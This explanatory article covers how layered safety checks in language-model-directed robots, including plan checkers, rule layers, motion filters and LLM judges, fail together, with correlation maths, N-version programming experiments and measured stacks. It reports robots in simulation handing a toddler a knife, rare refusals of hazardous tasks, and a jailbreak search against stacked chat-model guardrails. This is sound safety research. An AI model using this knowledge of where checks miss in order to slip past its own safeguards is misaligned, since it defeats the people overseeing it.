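# Correlated failures across layered safety checks in robots directed by language models

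## What safety checks stand between an instruction and a robot's movement?

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary speech or writing. A large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) works out the steps, and the robot's motors carry them out. A mistake at any stage can burn, cut or crush someone, so developers usually place several safety checks between the instruction and the movement. A check, or layer, is any one safeguard that can block or alter what the robot is about to do, and the stack is all the layers of one robot. Several layers protect better than one only to the extent that they fail on different occasions, which depends a good deal on which cameras, models and stored facts they share.

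### From instruction to motor command

The planner is the language model that turns an instruction into a sequence of skills, which are ready-made routines such as going to a place or grasping an object. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen, which the planner turns into a list of calls to these skills. The planner also needs a scene model, a stored description of the objects, people and places around the robot. Other software builds this description from camera images, and it often reaches the planner as text or a list of symbols.

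*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation step after the planner that turns each item of the plan into something the hardware can run, such as a function call, a Python script or a motor command. Motors and grippers then carry it out. The robot's perception software detects the result and passes it back to the planner, which can revise a plan that has gone wrong.

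This division of labor has a practical reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly fail when they must drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller trained beforehand.

Language models are nonetheless taking over more of the work of controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which general-purpose models directly controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation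 episode, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher the models put only five dishes in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) does away with the intermediate steps and turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that its engineers had trained to generate robot actions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents Google DeepMind's most capable model of this type. With no written plan between the picture and the movement, a plan check has nothing to read. What remains is the instruction on its way in and the motor commands on their way out. (A developer can also put a planner on top of a VLA and let the VLA perform the skills,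 which brings the plan back.)

The inside of a VLA is also hard to inspect. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) argues that end-to-end models like this entangle safety decisions with perception and language so thoroughly that current tools cannot verify them. It proposes splitting the model into two modules. The first condenses the image and the instruction into a short numerical summary. The second uses that summary and direct safety readings, such as laser-measured distances, to choose the action.

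### Four places for a check

An instruction check evaluates the wording of a request before the robot moves, and can reject all or part of it. The check runs once per request and is usually a language model, so it may take a second or more. This delay is harmless while the robot is standing still.

The simplest check is the planner's training to refuse harmful requests, which has proved weak on real hardware. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots through 300 trials of five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task.

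Even a model that refused every openly harmful request would still accept many dangerous instructions, because the wording often doesn't reveal the danger. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The roboticist George Pappas makes the same point in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), where he says a robot may pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

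A plan checker is meant to catch such cases by approving or rejecting the planner's plan before the robot carries it out. It usually takes in the plan and the scene model. It can reject the plan or send it back for another attempt, and it runs again whenever the planner revises the plan. Some plan checkers are language models. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes one such system, RuleGraph, in which one language-model agent turns general safety principles into rules for the particular room and robot, and a "Verification Agent" tests candidate plans against them. The Verification Agent also performs the instruction check, separating the legitimate parts of a request from the illegitimate ones so that the robot can still do the harmless parts. These count as two checks, but both depend on the same underlying model, so a gap in its knowledge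 could make both fail.

Other plan checkers use formal logic. SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), verifies plans with Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. SafeGate's framing comes from two international standards, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 12100 for machinery.

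SafeGate also checks individual skills. It attaches guards (conditions that must hold before an action may start) to certain actions, and it adds abort conditions that stop the robot partway. Such a check needs only one skill call and the current state of the world, and it can stop that step without discarding the rest of the plan. It is usually a rule layer, meaning a set of fixed, hand-written rules with no learned component, and testing a rule takes almost no time. Its weakness is that it relies on other components for the facts it tests. The rule "Never run the microwave with metal inside" works only if another component has detected the metal, and that component is very often a learned one.

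The last check before the motors is a motion filter, a controller that changes a movement command as little as needed to keep it within set limits, for instance on speed, force or distance from a person. It runs on every control cycle, often hundreds of times a second, so it cannot wait for a large language model. Most motion filters have no learned component, and they act on every command regardless of how the planner produced it. However, Kim and colleagues note that a physical filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in a given context, while a model that can judge the context is too slow to prevent a collision.

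### The modular guardrail proposal

In a position paper, Kim and colleagues argue for an architecture based on that last observation, but they do not test it. They write about foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then put to many uses. These include planners, VLAs and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

One account distinguishes three kinds of robot safety. Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as limits on collisions, joint angles and force. Decision safety means behaving appropriately given what the objects are and what is happening. In one of its examples, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, however gently it does so. Human-centered safety means that people nearby find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over months of living with it. A robot can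 satisfy every physical and contextual constraint and still not be safe in this third sense, because people's expectations differ and change.

The architecture has a monitoring layer and two gates. The monitoring layer observes the outputs of perception, planning and control through channels separate from the main pipeline, possibly with extra sensors, and issues risk signals. A decision gate uses these signals to screen plans. If the risk is too high, it blocks the plan and triggers either a new plan or a question to the user. An action gate then constrains the motor commands like any motion filter, but its limits can tighten when the monitoring layer reports more risk or uncertainty. Nothing may reach the motors without passing through the gates, and individual skills have no gates of their own.

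An example shows the benefit of coordinating the gates. A robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues instead have the monitoring layer set a keep-out region around the child, with a radius that accounts for heat as well as collision (for example, 1.0 meter instead of the 0.3 meters needed for collisions alone). The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance, and the robot slows down and sets the pan farther away. Their broader concern is that if each layer applies its strictest criteria separately, the robot will keep stopping unnecessarily.

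This cooperation, however, makes both gates in the example depend on one detection of the child. If the monitoring layer misses the child, neither gate has a keep-out region to enforce.

To limit shared failures, the paper requires that a guardrail share no parameters, training objectives or optimization procedures with the models it guards. Builders must also minimize other overlaps, such as common training text, because these could make the errors of the guardrail and the models coincide. The paper says this independence "may be hard to ensure in practice" when the guardrail is itself a foundation model. Even models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. The difficulty applies to the paper's own household robot, which has a language model as its planner and a language model among its judges. The paper calls for measures of statistical dependence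 that would show when such a guardrail is worth having, but does not supply one. It also notes that a decision gate built on a large model may be too slow to keep up with events, and suggests that the action gate apply cautious limits until the verdict arrives.

### Defense in depth

These checks follow the principle of defense in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains this principle with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, its holes are the conditions under which it fails, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Nuclear engineers, for example, try to make a plant run reliably, but they also add surveillance and emergency plans in case it doesn't.

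Robots have a particular need for layered safety checks because they act so often. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, observe that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time, at 10,000 movements a day, still makes 100 mistakes daily. Improving one component until that number is tolerable in a hospital is very hard, and combining several mediocre ones looks much easier. Dung and Mai compare a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. But if they always fail on the same occasions, they all fail together one time in ten, which is more often than the single safeguard fails. Real layers fall between these extremes. Dung and Mai's paper is a theoretical study of methods for making AI systems safe in general, and its figures are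 illustrations, not measurements from robots.

Another reason for engineers' confidence is that a robot's layers do different work. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) stress that a formally verified plan does not imply safe contact when the robot touches something, so a check on motion adds protection that no check on plans can give. Hamed Hassani, one of the researchers in Penn Engineering's account, says, "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end." That is a good argument for checking every stage, but it does not establish that any given hazard meets more than one working check, since a motion filter cannot, for instance, prevent a spark in a microwave.

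### A bowl of soup

Suppose someone tells a household robot to warm the soup and bring it to the table. The soup is in a bowl with a metal spoon in it, and a toddler is in the room. The planner produces an ordinary plan: put the bowl in the microwave, heat it for two minutes, take it out, carry it to the table, and set it down. The spoon could spark in the microwave and start a fire, and the hot soup could scald the toddler if they grab at the bowl.

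The robot is imaginary but plausible. It has one camera, in its head, and a VLM turns the images into the scene model. A single language model serves as planner, instruction checker and plan checker, with a different prompt for each role.

| Check | Input | Model doing the checking | Use of the head camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction check | The words of the request | Same language model as the planner | None |
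| Plan checker | The plan and the scene model | Same language model as the planner | Through the scene model |
| Rule layer on each skill | The skill call and the scene model | None (fixed rules) | Through the scene model |
| Motion filter | The motor command, the robot's joint sensors, and people's positions from the scene model | None (fixed limits) | For people's positions only |

The instruction check, the plan checker and the planner all use the same model. The plan checker, the rule layer and the motion filter all rely on the scene model, and therefore on the same camera and vision-language model. The joint sensors are the only input used by a single check, and they measure the robot's own arm.

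If the rim of the bowl hides the metal spoon from the camera, the scene model lists a bowl of soup and no metal. The instruction check passes the request because its words are harmless. The plan checker passes the plan because warming soup is a normal use of a microwave. The rule layer forbids metal in the microwave, but the scene model contains no metal to trigger that rule. The motion filter keeps the arm at a safe speed as it puts the bowl and spoon in the microwave.

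The toddler gives the safety layers more information to act on, but recent evidence suggests that a language model may handle even a visible child badly. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in text and then controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but when Claude Haiku 5.5 controlled the robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so nobody should expect that rate in a home. They attribute the gap between text and robot control to the models often misunderstanding their surroundings.

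In the soup kitchen, a plan checker whose scene model includes the child can request an adult's help before the robot picks up anything hot. The motion filter can keep the bowl away from the child, but the distance depends on whether another component has signaled that the soup is hot. Without that signal, the filter keeps only enough distance to avoid a collision, and the 0.3 meters in the hot-pan example is within many toddlers' reach. If the counter hides the child from the camera, both checks lose the child's position at the same moment.

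## Why can the miss rates of two checks not simply be multiplied?

In the soup kitchen, one hidden child causes two checks to fail at once. Multiplying their miss rates would not have revealed that danger, because the product gives the chance that both miss only when a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other. Engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software for aircraft and nuclear reactors safer by running several versions of a program side by side. Their experiments used ordinary programs, not robots, but the mathematics applies to any two checks.

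### A thousand hazardous plans

A miss is a hazardous case that a check lets through, and the joint miss rate is the share of hazardous cases that every check lets through. For two checks with miss rates p1 and p2, judged on the same cases, the joint miss rate is exactly:

joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + phi × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the simple product, and the second corrects it. Phi, the error correlation, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to misses. To calculate it, a developer gives each case a 1 if the first check missed it and a 0 if not, does the same for the second check, and correlates the two sets of values. If phi is zero, the misses are uncorrelated and the product gives the correct joint miss rate. A positive phi means the checks miss the same cases more often than they would by chance, and a negative phi means they do so less often. *How Diverse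 Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the formula to filters around chat models, but it holds for any pair of yes-or-no outcomes.

Suppose a developer runs two plan checkers over the same 1,000 hazardous plans, and each misses 100 of them.

| Phi | Both miss | Only the first misses | Only the second misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 | 54 | 846 |
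| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of unsafe plans. If their misses are uncorrelated, 10 of every 1,000 unsafe plans get past both, which is the 1% that multiplication gives. If the misses have a phi correlation of 0.4, the proportion that gets past both rises by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 36 plans per 1,000, for a total of 46.

The conditional miss rate is how often one check misses among the cases another check has already missed. Here the first checker let 100 plans through and the second misses 46 of those, so the second checker's conditional miss rate is 46%, even though it misses only 10% of plans overall. (Reliability engineers use a related ratio, the beta factor, for failures with a shared cause.)

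The second checker is still worth having, since it stops 54 of the 100 plans that the first let through. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second safeguard but does not eliminate it, as long as the second blocks some of what the first lets through. The harm comes from overstating safety, because a developer who multiplied the miss rates would report that 1% of hazardous plans get through, when the true figure is 4.6%.

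This error grows as the checks improve. When two checks have the same miss rate p, the conditional miss rate is p + phi × (1 − p), which is at least phi when phi is positive. If both checkers improve until they miss 1% of plans while phi stays at 0.4, the joint miss rate falls from 4.6% to about 0.4%. This is roughly an elevenfold improvement, whereas multiplying the miss rates would give a hundredfold one.

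Phi has a trap of its own. It can reach 1 only if the two checks miss exactly the same cases, which is impossible when one of them misses more cases than the other. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on the actions of software agents, gives the highest possible value when p1 is the smaller miss rate:

maximum phi = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

If a good checker misses 20 of the 1,000 plans and a weak one misses 200, including the same 20, the weak checker catches none of the plans that the good one misses. Its conditional miss rate is 100%, yet phi is only 0.29, which looks like a mild correlation. A value of phi therefore means little without each checker's overall miss rate.

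The formula also assumes that both checks examine the same case. In a working robot, a plan checker may send a plan back to the planner to be rewritten, so the rule layer receives a different plan from the one first checked. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the same warning about filters that alter a chat prompt before passing it on. The formula describes two checks tested side by side, so the assembled stack must be tested separately.

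### Hard cases

The obvious way to get a low phi is to have different people build the checks separately. In N-version programming, which rests on this idea, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. Its supporters reasoned that teams who never spoke to each other would seldom make the same mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separate development does not produce independent failures, even when it works perfectly. Their model starts from the difficulty of a case, which in terms of checks is the share of all the checks that developers might have built that would miss it. Call this share θ. If a developer picks two checks at random and without reference to each other, the chance that both miss that particular case is θ × θ. Averaged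 over all cases, the joint miss rate is therefore the mean of θ². Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives something else, the square of the mean of θ. The two are related by a standard identity:

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, so it is positive whenever some cases are harder than others. Two separately built checks will then, on average, miss together more often than the product of their miss rates suggests.

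Now suppose that 750 of the same 1,000 plans are easy and 250 are hard. Each check catches every easy plan and misses 40% of the hard ones, so it misses 100 plans, or 10% overall, as before. Both checks miss 16% of the hard plans (40% of 40%), which is 40 plans instead of 10. The mean of θ² is 0.04, the square of the mean is 0.01, and the variance is the remaining 0.03. Phi is 0.33, even though the checks share no components and neither influences the other.

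The miss rates cannot simply be multiplied because a miss by one check changes the chance that the next will miss. Before any check has run, a given plan has a one in four chance of being hard. If the first check misses it, the plan is certainly hard, so the second check has a 40% chance of missing it too, as does every further check. After a third check, 16 dangerous plans would remain undetected, compared with the one predicted by multiplication.

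Assuming that failures are independent can greatly overstate the benefit of redundancy, even when the average failure rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee considered a program that fails on only two inputs in 10,000, with all the failures falling on about 1% of the inputs. Five versions voting together failed about a hundred times less often than one version, but assuming independence predicted that they would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Eckhardt and Lee chose this distribution of failures for illustration, because nobody had measured a real one.

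### Different methods, different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If two teams use different methods, each case has a separate difficulty under each method. The joint miss rate is then the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. A covariance can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative, so the joint miss rate can equal the product or fall below it.

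Suppose each method in the example still has 250 hard plans and misses 40% of them, but the two sets of hard plans may differ.

| Hard plans common to both methods | Plans both checks miss | Phi | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 125 | 20 | 0.11 | 20% |
| About 62 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 0% |

Each check is as good in the last row as in the first, but the rows differ in how well the second check catches what the first misses. This is the best theoretical argument for putting very different kinds of check in one robot, such as a language model and a motion filter.

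Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review both models in *Modelling software design diversity*. Their main example, a reactor protection system in which either of two channels can shut the plant down, has the same logic as a robot in which any layer can block an action. They accept that negative correlation is possible, but see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. The one negative value they cite comes from an experiment they call rather contrived. They conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between two versions.

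Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against giving up too much reliability to gain diversity. A second check that is independent of the first but misses half of all hazards would let through 50 of the 100 plans the first checker missed, compared with 46 for the correlated checker with a phi of 0.4.

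### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of the independence assumption. Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification, were told not to discuss the project, and received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. To be accepted, each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that this screening would not weed out mistakes that several students had made.

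All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs.

However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment and a recent repetition of it, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. The statistical test gave a score of 100.51, and any score above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

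One pair of programs in the published data shows that phi can be very misleading on its own. A program from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same 97. The Virginia program was therefore nearly useless as a backup for the Irvine program, even though it failed on only 0.23% of inputs overall. The phi for this pair is just 0.20, because the Virginia program also failed on some 2,200 other inputs.

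About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but fails at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of 0 or 180 degrees. The researchers attributed these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested.

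Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found pairs of programs whose failures were correlated even though their logical errors appeared different, because certain unusual inputs caused trouble in several parts of the solution. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a study of 20 redundant programs, also traced such failures to both related and unrelated errors. Finding no identical flaws in the designs of two checks therefore does not establish that they will fail separately.

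### The dispute

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped originate N-version programming, and from his former students. Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that the programs came from a "casual programming process", with too little testing and too small a task, and that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed only 0.07% of the time on average, a lower rate than in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, which were an entry requirement for the experiment.

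The critics also reported a different result from their own study of six flight-control programs, where only one identical pair was found among 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, since different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that the UCLA group had published no test of whether failures coincided. They added that the group's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

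The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether failures are independent. A later NASA-led study, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected independence. It used 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the critics' own. It is less clear whether better development methods would reduce the correlation. Nobody had compared methods in a controlled experiment, and the university studies used students, as Knight and Leveson acknowledge. Brilliant and colleagues expected minor changes in the development environment to make little difference.

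When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in voting groups of three, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about one. Littlewood and colleagues note that the results varied widely and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The same task, forty years later

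In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and gave every combination the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Those 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed.

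Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115. Using products from different companies often made no difference. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from one mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. Voting in groups of three nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It helped most against the rare very bad program, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times.

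Language models wrote these programs, which performed no safety checks. But the result weakens the hope that choosing models from different vendors will by itself keep a robot's planner and its checker from making the same mistakes.

### Parts, knowledge and difficulty

Correlated misses in a robot can have three sources, and each calls for a different remedy.

Shared parts are the easiest cause of correlated failure to find, because they appear on a wiring diagram. In the soup kitchen, the plan checker and the rule layer both read the scene model, so an error in that model affects both, however well each one works. The remedy is to give one of them a separate source of information.

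Two checks can have the same gap in their knowledge even if a diagram shows no connection between them. The students who forgot about the angle of 180 degrees had exchanged no code, but they had all missed the same point of geometry. Two language models from different companies could both have failed to learn that a bowl with a gilded rim can spark in a microwave. Giving each model its own camera would not help, because both would see the rim and neither would recognize the danger. A check that works on a different principle might help, such as a rule against microwaving anything with metallic decoration.

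Shared difficulty arises when the case itself is hard for both checks. If the metal spoon has sunk beneath the soup, no camera can see it, and a second VLM given the same view will do no better than the first. The robot needs another kind of evidence, or a procedure that makes the case easy, such as asking whether there is anything in the bowl.

The last two are hard to separate. As Littlewood and colleagues observe, the difficulty of a case depends on how people build the programs that handle it. If every candidate checker learned from much the same text, cases missing from that text will look difficult, even though a person or a simple sensor might find them trivial. Using separate training data does not necessarily remove the overlap either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found error correlations near 0.60 between image classifiers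 with separate training data and different designs.

Researchers can try to isolate the effect of difficulty by grouping cases that are about equally hard and calculating phi within each group. In the example with 250 hard plans, phi among those plans is zero because difficulty was the only thing the checks had in common. Real cases have no difficulty label, though, and Yang found that the share of the correlation due to difficulty varied by a factor of about two depending on how difficulty was measured and how a miss was defined. Any correlation that remains is therefore weak evidence of shared knowledge. Developers can test the effect of a shared part, such as the scene model, more directly by correcting it by hand, rerunning both checks on the plans that both missed, and counting how many they now catch.

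## What have measurements of whole safety stacks found?

To measure how often several checks miss the same hazards, a developer has to run all of them on the same hazardous cases and record which cases each one misses. No published study appears to have done this for a robot, although several have tested robot stacks in other ways. The two closest studies are on software agents and chat models.

### Rules and judges for software agents

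Yang studied checks on software agents, which are language models that run commands and change files on a computer. One command can delete a company's database, so developers often put a set of rules and one or more language-model judges between the agent and the computer. A robot's rule layer and plan checker serve similar purposes.

The test used 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rule layer was a list of 174 text patterns. The four judges were chat models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each check returned one of four verdicts on the proposed action: allow, warn, block, or send to a human for review. A miss is a dangerous action that a check allowed or only warned about.

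One Anthropic judge missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%, and the rule layer missed 13.4%. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss 1.4% of the actions. Both missed seven, or 1.3%. A second Anthropic judge also missed 59 actions. If the two judges' misses were independent, both would be expected to miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 29, or 5.2%.

The second judge was about eight times as likely to miss an action if the first judge had missed it. It missed 49% of the 59 actions that the first judge missed, and 6% of the other 501. The rule layer's miss rate was almost the same in both groups, at 12% and 14% respectively.

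### How many layers a stack is worth

Kim and colleagues called for a measure of dependence between a guardrail and the models it guards. Yang's measure could serve. It converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

layers' worth = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

Dividing the log of two layers' joint miss rate by the log of the geometric mean of their individual miss rates (the square root of their product) gives the number of independent layers they are worth. If the two layers fail independently, their joint miss rate is the geometric mean squared, so the result is 2. For the two Anthropic judges it is ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), or 1.32, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. The rule layer and the first judge together were worth 2.06 independent layers.

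A stack can score well above 1 even when its second layer is useless. If the weaker check misses everything that the better one misses, the joint miss rate equals the better check's own rate. This gives the lowest score the pair can have, which Yang calls the floor:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

In the earlier example, a good checker missed 20 of 1,000 plans and a weak one missed 200, including the same 20. The weak checker adds nothing, but the pair still scores 1.42. Yang reports an extreme case, a list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the dangerous actions. Paired with a judge, the list scored between 1.91 and 1.97. Those scores are weak evidence of near-independence because the floors, the scores if the list had added nothing, were already 1.83 to 1.88.

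In the figures so far, a request for human review counts as a catch. Yang also reports a strict count that treats it as a miss, because a request doesn't stop anything if nobody answers it.

| Stack (strict count) | Layers' worth | Floor | Dangerous actions that every layer missed, of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 27 to 53 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
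| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 7 to 14 |
| Rule layer and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

The rule layer with any single judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. The median phi was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rule layer and a judge. The score in the last row is very uncertain because it is based on two actions. Changing the vendor made little difference. Yang ran a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on two of the three collections of actions, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

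A check's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. Yang extended the rule layer with patterns for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Behind any three of the judges, the longer list caught nothing that the shorter one had missed. The judges already blocked almost every action that the longer list newly caught.

Miss rates also go out of date. Yang recorded which model version answered each request and found that an older version had answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches, usually without notice. In a repeat with fixed versions, another judge's misses fell from 95 to 21, but the pattern of correlations hardly changed. A developer whose robot calls a hosted model should therefore expect to remeasure each layer's miss rate more often than the overlap between layers.

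### Where the rule layer was weak

The rule layer did well mainly on the collections of actions its developers had used to improve it. They had tuned it on one of the three collections and patched it whenever an action in another exposed a gap, and it missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each. The third collection covered cloud accounts, databases and similar systems that the standard rules did not target. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions there (52.9%), which would make it a weak backup even if its errors were independent of the other layers' errors.

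Yang did not establish independence either. A small sample can show a correlation near zero even when the true correlation is moderate, so Yang set a test before collecting the final verdicts from the Anthropic judges. The test used the odds ratio, which is 1 when a miss by one check doesn't change the odds of a miss by the other. A pair passed if the 90% interval for its odds ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four rule-and-judge pairs passed, though three had too little data to pass even if the true ratio had been exactly 1. The advantage of the rule pairs is also clear only when all three collections are pooled, because the uncertainty ranges overlap within each collection.

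The advantage of pairing the rule layer with a judge shrank on another team's set of risky computer commands. The rule layer missed 431 of the 558 commands that Yang could score, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. The rule-and-judge pairs came only 43% to 49% of the way from their floors to full independence, compared with 11% to 19% for pairs of judges. Much of the rule-and-judge pairs' remaining overlap was associated with the difficulty of the commands, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

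Finally, nobody was trying to beat the checks during these measurements. An attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them, so a score near 2 does not guarantee protection against attacks.

### Sending the decision to a human

The OpenAI judge flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. The other judges flagged between 2 and 17, and the rule layer flagged 3. The study had no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether review would have prevented harm. Yang therefore calculated every result twice, once assuming that it would have and once assuming that it would not. Five conclusions depended on which assumption was used.

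| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judge's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its phi with the Anthropic judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Layers' worth of its pairs with them | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Dangerous actions it caught that the three Anthropic judges all missed | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which a rule-and-judge pair significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

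Yang calls all five changes reversals, though that is a strong word for the small change in layers' worth. All five make the OpenAI judge look worse. It looks like the most accurate of the four and the least correlated with the rest when review counts as a catch, but it is ordinary on both measures when review counts as a miss.

Robot developers must also decide how to count the cases where a check asks the user a question. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* reports these deferrals as a separate outcome. The language-model checks in its comparison matched SafeGate's perfect record on unsafe tasks, but they deferred so many safe tasks that the paper describes them as impractical. A question also has to reach someone in time, which is easier before the soup goes into the microwave than after the robot has picked up the hot bowl.

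### Seven checks around a chat model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven checks against an attacker that adapts. They put the checks around two open chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and used an automated search to look for prompts that would draw out 100 harmful behaviors. The checks were a guard model (a separate language model that classifies prompts and replies), two filters on the text of the prompt, two detectors that read the chat model's internal activity, a cautionary instruction to the chat model, and a vote over its replies to slightly altered copies of the prompt.

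Their main contribution is to separate three quantities that earlier work had tended to blur:

- Behavior overlap is the extent to which the same harmful behaviors get past two checks when the attacker may write a different prompt for each check.
- Prompt overlap is the extent to which one and the same prompt gets past both. The formula for the joint miss rate needs this quantity.
- The stack breach rate is how often the attacker succeeds against all the checks assembled and running together.

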